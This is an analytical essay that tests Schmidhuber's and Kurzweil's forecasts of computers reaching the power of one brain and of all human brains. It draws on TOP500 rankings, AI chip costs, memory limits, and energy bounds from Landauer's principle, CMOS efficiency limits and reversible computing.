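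IBM's BlueGene/L led the TOP500 ranking in June 2006, at 280.6 trillion operations per second according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2006). If that was 1% of a brain's computing power, a whole brain performs 2.8 × 10^16 operations per second, fairly close to his 2001 figure. TOP500's *Highlights* (2015) gives the speed of Tianhe-2, the Chinese machine that led in November 2015, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the speed of the current leader.

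| Date | Machine | Operations per second (64-bit) | Brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | BlueGene/L | 2.8 × 10^14 | 0.01 |
| November 2015 | Tianhe-2 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 1.2 |
| November 2026 | LineShine | 2.2 × 10^18 | 78 |
| 2031 | forecast | 2.8 × 10^20 | 10,000 |

The 2015 forecast was right on its own terms, but progress toward the 2031 forecast is well behind schedule. Steady growth from 1% of a brain to 10,000 brains would have reached about 800 brains by now, ten times LineShine's figure. The top speed rose 120-fold in the nine years to 2015 but only 65-fold in the eleven years since, and it would have to rise nearly 130-fold from its current level to meet the forecast by 2031. At the pace since 2015, the fastest machine in 2031 will have the computing power of about 500 brains.

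The brain estimate matters here too, as does the benchmark. By Moravec's figure, BlueGene/L had already passed one brain in 2006, while by the 2017 ceiling LineShine reaches only 2% of one. On a benchmark that depends more on moving data than on arithmetic, LineShine performs 22 × 10^15 operations per second, about 1% of its Linpack speed and less than one brain by the 2006 measure.

The TOP500 also omits most of the largest AI machines. 翁 (2026) reports in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that only 27 of the 500 systems on the latest list are new, the fewest ever, and that new hardware is going to AI data centers instead. The article cites an Epoch AI estimate that AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s are in use worldwide.

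In 16-bit arithmetic, matching 10,000 brains by the 2006 measure takes about 280,000 H100s, or less than 2% of that total. Five American cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If they still do, they average about two million H100-equivalents each, so a single cluster of the required size very probably exists. By this count, the 2031 forecast has come true about five years early.

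This count is much more lenient than the TOP500's because it uses 16-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones, and peak speed instead of measured speed. It also reflects much higher spending. The cluster would need about 110,000 GB300s, costing almost $5 billion, while Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer from 2020, cost about $1 billion, including development. Schmidhuber's forecast for the fastest machines set no limit on spending, so the AI cluster counts as a success for that forecast, but it is little evidence of whether brain-scale hardware is cheap.

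### A cheap network the size of the cortex

In his 2017 essay, Schmidhuber also forecast that "rather cheap" LSTMs would grow tenfold every five years, from about 10^9 connections to 10^14, the size of a human cortex, in 2042. On that schedule, networks should have about 6 × 10^10 connections in 2026. Some have far more. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025 for anyone to download, has a trillion (10^12), which the schedule doesn't reach until 2032.

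Part of the lead comes from design. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its connections for each piece of text it processes, so it needs much less arithmetic than its size suggests, whereas an LSTM uses all its connections at every step. Much of the rest comes from spending more money on hardware. A billion connections at 32 bits each take up 4 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary graphics card. A trillion at 8 bits each take up 1,000 gigabytes, which requires four GB300s costing about $170,000. 翁 cites Epoch figures showing that the amount of AI computing the industry adds each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Price-performance is growing only about 1.5-fold a year, so spending must be growing about 1.7-fold a year.

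A network with the full 10^14 connections needs far more chips for memory than for arithmetic. At one byte per connection, it needs 100 terabytes, which would fill about 350 GB300s costing $15 million. If the network uses every connection 100 times a second, it performs 10^16 multiplications and as many additions each second, which eight GB300s could handle at peak speed. But the chips must also read all 100 terabytes from memory 100 times a second. One GB300 reads about 8 terabytes a second, so this takes 1,250 of them.

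A data center can reduce the reading by fetching each connection once and using it for many users at the same time, which a cheap machine with one user can't do. A network that used each connection about once a second, as the brain seems to, would also need far less reading but would still have to hold 100 terabytes. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich faced the same storage obstacle when he simulated a brain. He lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synapses, so the program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

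Memory is also getting cheaper more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory on NVIDIA's data-center GPUs doubles about every 3.3 years, while their prices double about every five. Memory per dollar therefore doubles only about once a decade. If that continues, the $15 million will fall to about $5 million by 2042.

Slower storage is much cheaper. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) put the brain's contents at 10 to 100 terabytes, which disks could hold for $300 to $3,000, but hardware that matched the brain's internal communication would have cost $200 million to $7 billion. Even if the hundredfold rule holds, a cheap cortex-sized network by 2042 thus also depends on cheaper fast memory or on a design that reads only a small part of the network at a time.

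### Software and training

Even a machine with enough speed and memory might not be able to do what a brain does. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and computing power didn't seem to be the main obstacle.

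Grace's 2015 calculation supports the same conclusion. At 2015 prices, Moravec's estimate implied that brain-scale computing cost about $3 an hour. Machines weren't replacing people at that price, so either the estimate was too low or the software was missing.

In machine learning, producing the software also takes computing power. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 operations to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. If the same ratio held for a system that used a brain-scale machine for one second per answer, training it on that machine would take a billion seconds, or 32 years. A thousand such machines could do it in 12 days if they divided the work perfectly.

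Moravec anticipated this arrangement, in which large computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, would do the training and each robot would receive a copy of the result. Training costs therefore don't rule out cheap brain-scale AI, because many users can share them. But someone must first pay for a much larger machine, so the price of one brain's worth of hardware isn't enough to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

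Schmidhuber raised the objection himself in both 2006 papers and answered that he was convinced software would keep up. Theorists had described mathematically optimal problem solvers, though he admitted these were not yet practical, and practical learning methods such as the LSTM were improving quickly. He also thought that better hardware had driven much of AI's recent progress, because methods such as statistical speech recognition became useful once ordinary computers were fast enough to run them.

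His second reason has held up better than his first. AI software has advanced enormously since 2006, mostly through neural networks trained with large amounts of data and hardware. The mathematically optimal solvers have contributed little directly. Cheaper computing has helped produce the software as well as run it, so the hardware forecast is more relevant to AI than a simple count of operations would suggest.

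## Checking the forecast for all human brains combined

Schmidhuber's figure of 50 years follows from the hundredfold rule. Ten billion brains have 10^10 times the computing power of one brain, and five decades of hundredfold growth also multiply computing per dollar by 10^10. The world has a little over eight billion people, not ten billion, but using the actual population would shorten the forecast by less than six months.

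The estimate of one brain's computing speed affects the date when the 50-year wait begins, but not its length. If one brain performs B operations per second, all human brains combined perform 10^10 × B, so the ratio is 10^10 for any B. The growth rate affects both the start date and the length of the wait, which is 100 / log₁₀ F years if computing per dollar grows by a factor of F per decade.

The table starts from the average price of 16-bit computing on AI chips in late 2025, in constant dollars. The last three columns give the year in which $1,000 would buy the computing power of ten billion brains, using Moravec's estimate for one brain (10^14 operations per second), Schmidhuber's 2001 estimate (10^16) and his 2017 ceiling (10^20).

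| Factor per decade | Basis | Years from one brain to all | All brains, at 10^14 each | At 10^16 each | At 10^20 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | thousandfold rule | 33 | 2059 | 2066 | 2079 |
| 100 | hundredfold rule | 50 | 2076 | 2086 | 2106 |
| 54 | Epoch AI, chips bought 2023–2025 | 58 | 2084 | 2095 | 2119 |
| 17 | Epoch AI, GPUs 2006–2021 | 82 | 2108 | 2124 | 2157 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best-value GPU of each month | 100 | 2126 | 2146 | 2186 |

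For all human brains combined, the growth rate matters about as much as the choice of brain estimate, because a small difference in the rate compounds for decades. For a single brain, the choice of estimate mattered far more than the rate.

### Why the dates moved

In his 2006 paper, Schmidhuber expected individual machines to approach the power of all human brains combined between 2030 and 2040. His 2022 keynote, as Malinga reported it, put this 50 years after the first brain-scale device, so in 2072 at the earliest. The 32-year gap between 2040 and 2072 has three causes. The 2006 paper's own growth rate implies 2048 rather than 2040, which accounts for eight years. The keynote's lower growth rate lengthens the wait after the first brain-scale device from 33 years to 50, which adds 17. Counting from 2022 instead of 2015 adds the remaining seven.

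A few months after the keynote, Schmidhuber (2022) made a forecast that looks bolder. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* extrapolated the trend to cheap computers with a thousand times the power of all human brains combined before the end of this century. At a hundredfold per decade, the extra factor of 1,000 adds only 15 years, so getting there from a single brain's power takes 65 years and requires a cheap brain-scale computer by 2035. If a brain performs 10^16 operations per second and "cheap" means $1,000, that computer arrives about a year too late. If "cheap" means the Z3's inflation-adjusted price, about $450,000, it arrives 12 years early. If computing per dollar grows 54-fold per decade instead, a $1,000 computer with a thousand times the power of all human brains arrives around 2113.

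### Kurzweil's date of 2049

Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. He also assumed that one brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, which gives 10^26 for humanity. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one brain around 2023 and that of all human brains only 26 years later, around 2049.

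The wait is shorter because Kurzweil assumed that the growth rate itself keeps rising. In his model, better computers help people design computers, and the money available for the work also grows exponentially. He fitted this curve to the machines of the twentieth century:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The curve implies growth of about 2,000-fold per decade in 2023 and 35,000-fold per decade in 2049. For the end of 2025, it gives about 10^17 calculations per second for $1,000. AI chips at the average price delivered about 9 × 10^13 in 16-bit arithmetic, over 1,000 times less. Even in 4-bit arithmetic, they fell short by a factor of about 300. Kurzweil's 10^26 is still a convenient figure for all human brains combined, but price-performance is too far below the curve for 2049 to be a plausible date for reaching it.

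### Bremermann's limit is too distant to matter

Schmidhuber accepts that physics will eventually stop the trend, and cites a limit from a 1982 paper by the mathematician and biophysicist Hans-Joachim Bremermann. Under this limit, a one-kilogram, one-liter computer can perform at most about 10^51 operations per second on at most 10^32 bits. The speed limit follows from quantum mechanics, in which a system's energy determines how fast it can change state. The calculation counts the computer's entire mass as usable energy.

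At a hundredfold per decade, the Z3's one operation per second grows to 10^51 after 255 years, in 2196, which is Schmidhuber's "circa 2200". Because the trend is per dollar and the limit is per kilogram, this date depends on the Z3's price buying one kilogram of computer by then. If it buys 100 kilograms, the trend can last another decade. Turning the whole solar system, about 2 × 10^30 kilograms, into computers would add only some 150 years. After that, as Schmidhuber points out, the speed of light would make it impossible to gather new mass fast enough for exponential growth.

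The limit is 10^25 times the 10^26 operations per second needed for all brains, so it doesn't rule out that forecast. But it is a poor guide to what anyone could build, because a computer at the limit would have a temperature of about a billion kelvin, according to the 2001 text that The History of Computing Project reprinted.

### Energy runs out much sooner

NVIDIA's H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that efficiency, 10^26 operations per second would take about 71 terawatts. World electricity demand in 2025 was 31,779 terawatt-hours, an average of 3.6 terawatts, according to data from the think tank Ember cited in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). A single machine with the computing power of all human brains would therefore need about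 20 times the world's electricity. Ten billion human brains, at about 20 watts each, use about 200 gigawatts.

Better chips will reduce the demand, but conventional computing requires a minimum amount of energy. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release heat. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and the lost entropy has to go into the surroundings. The minimum heat per bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. If each operation erased a single bit, 10^26 operations per second would need about 290 kilowatts.

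Real operations erase more than that. An operation on two 8-bit numbers that returns one 8-bit number loses at least 8 bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) therefore assumes about 10 erased bits per operation, which raises the minimum to about 3 megawatts.

Cooling the computer does not get around the limit. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the Landauer limit at −269°C, where the limit is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. But even an ideal refrigerator would use about 70 joules to remove each joule of heat, which brings the total back to five times the room-temperature limit, and real refrigerators use more.

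### How much better conventional chips can get

Conventional chips will probably stop improving long before they reach the Landauer limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the maximum energy efficiency of CMOS, the technology behind almost all of today's processors. The estimate adds up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them.

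A transistor that stores a bit reliably needs 10 to 100 times more energy than the Landauer limit. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch, so the minimum is about 30 switches per operation. Control circuits could raise that to 3,000. The energy to charge and discharge a wire depends on its length, its capacitance per centimeter and the square of the voltage. Shorter wires and lower voltages would reduce this energy, but the capacitance per centimeter has hardly changed since 2007.

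Ho and colleagues sampled values from the plausible range for each of these quantities. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A multiplier for 16-bit numbers needs roughly 16 times as much circuitry as one for 4-bit numbers, so the equivalent is 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is large, and in their summary they give a range of 50 to 1,000 times. Forethought was still using the 200-fold figure in March 2025.

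| Operations per second for all brains | Power at H100 efficiency | At the estimated CMOS limit | At the Landauer limit, one bit per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (10^14 per brain) | 0.7 terawatts | 3.4 gigawatts | 2.9 kilowatts |
| 10^26 (10^16 per brain) | 71 terawatts | 340 gigawatts | 290 kilowatts |
| 10^30 (10^20 per brain) | 710,000 terawatts | 3,400 terawatts | 2.9 gigawatts |

At the CMOS limit, a machine performing 10^26 operations per second would use nearly a tenth of the world's electricity. For comparison, all the world's data centers used 788 terawatt-hours in a year, or 90 gigawatts on average, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (2026). Someone could conceivably build such a machine, but it would be expensive.

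The limit is also fairly close. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in AI hardware at roughly 40% a year. At that pace, a 207-fold gain over the H100 takes 16 years, so that room for improvement runs out in the late 2030s. A thousandfold gain takes about 20 years.

So far, energy has been a minor part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 bought for $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But if energy efficiency can rise only 207-fold, the electricity for the same amount of computing will never cost less than about $15 at that price. Even with free chips, the total cost could fall only about 2,200-fold from its 2023 level. At a hundredfold per decade, it would reach that limit by about 2040. Schmidhuber's rule covers only the hardware, so chip prices could keep falling after that, but this would do little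 to reduce the total cost.

The problem is worst for the small device in Schmidhuber's talks. If it costs $1,000 and its owner spends another $1,000 on electricity over five years, it can draw about 230 watts. At the estimated CMOS limit, that is enough power for about 7 × 10^16 operations per second, or seven brains at 10^16 each. Ten billion brains would require more than 1,000 times the efficiency that the Landauer limit allows, even if each operation erased only one bit. With Moravec's much lower brain estimate, the device would still need 13 times the efficiency that the Landauer limit allows.

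### Computing without erasing

Schmidhuber wrote in his 2002 paper on the search algorithm OOPS that ordinary computing would run into fundamental heating problems within a few decades, and that reversible computing could avoid them. The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backward, so in principle it has no such minimum energy use per operation.

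The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how this could work for any computation, as Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* explains. An ordinary computer that adds 3 and 5 keeps the 8 and discards the numbers it came from. Bennett's computer keeps a record of its steps, copies the answer, and then runs backward until the record is gone and the machine is back in its initial state. This takes about twice as many steps and needs extra memory for the record. The method suits OOPS unusually well because OOPS already undoes every change made by the programs it tests. Neural networks, which account for most of today's AI work, may not be as easy to convert.

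The circuits must also change. An ordinary chip switches voltages abruptly and loses the stored energy as heat. A reversible chip raises and lowers them gradually and can recover most of the energy. Ideally, running a reversible circuit 1,000 times slower cuts the loss per operation 1,000-fold, but keeping the same total speed then requires 1,000 times as many circuits. Under the hundredfold rule, hardware takes 15 years to become 1,000 times cheaper, so reversible computing could remove the energy limit and still delay the growth of computing per dollar.

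Reversible computing hardware is at an early stage. Vaire Computing, a London startup, tested a chip called Ice River in August 2025. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. That is about one year's normal improvement in AI hardware. Michael Frank, a Vaire scientist who has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, called it the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that recycles energy. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe, in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, that the chip's logic consisted only of simple circuits such as adders. She said the second chip would aim for competitive speed, power use and size.

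Vaire wants to build an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as efficient as a conventional one, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*, and states on its website that all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University who found the Ice River result exciting, told Science News that the technology would take a long time to become mainstream. A 4,000-fold improvement on the H100 would cut the power needed for 10^26 operations per second to about 18 gigawatts, still the output of more than a dozen large nuclear reactors. Engineers would have to improve efficiency by a further factor of nearly 80 million to fit the same computing into a 230-watt device.
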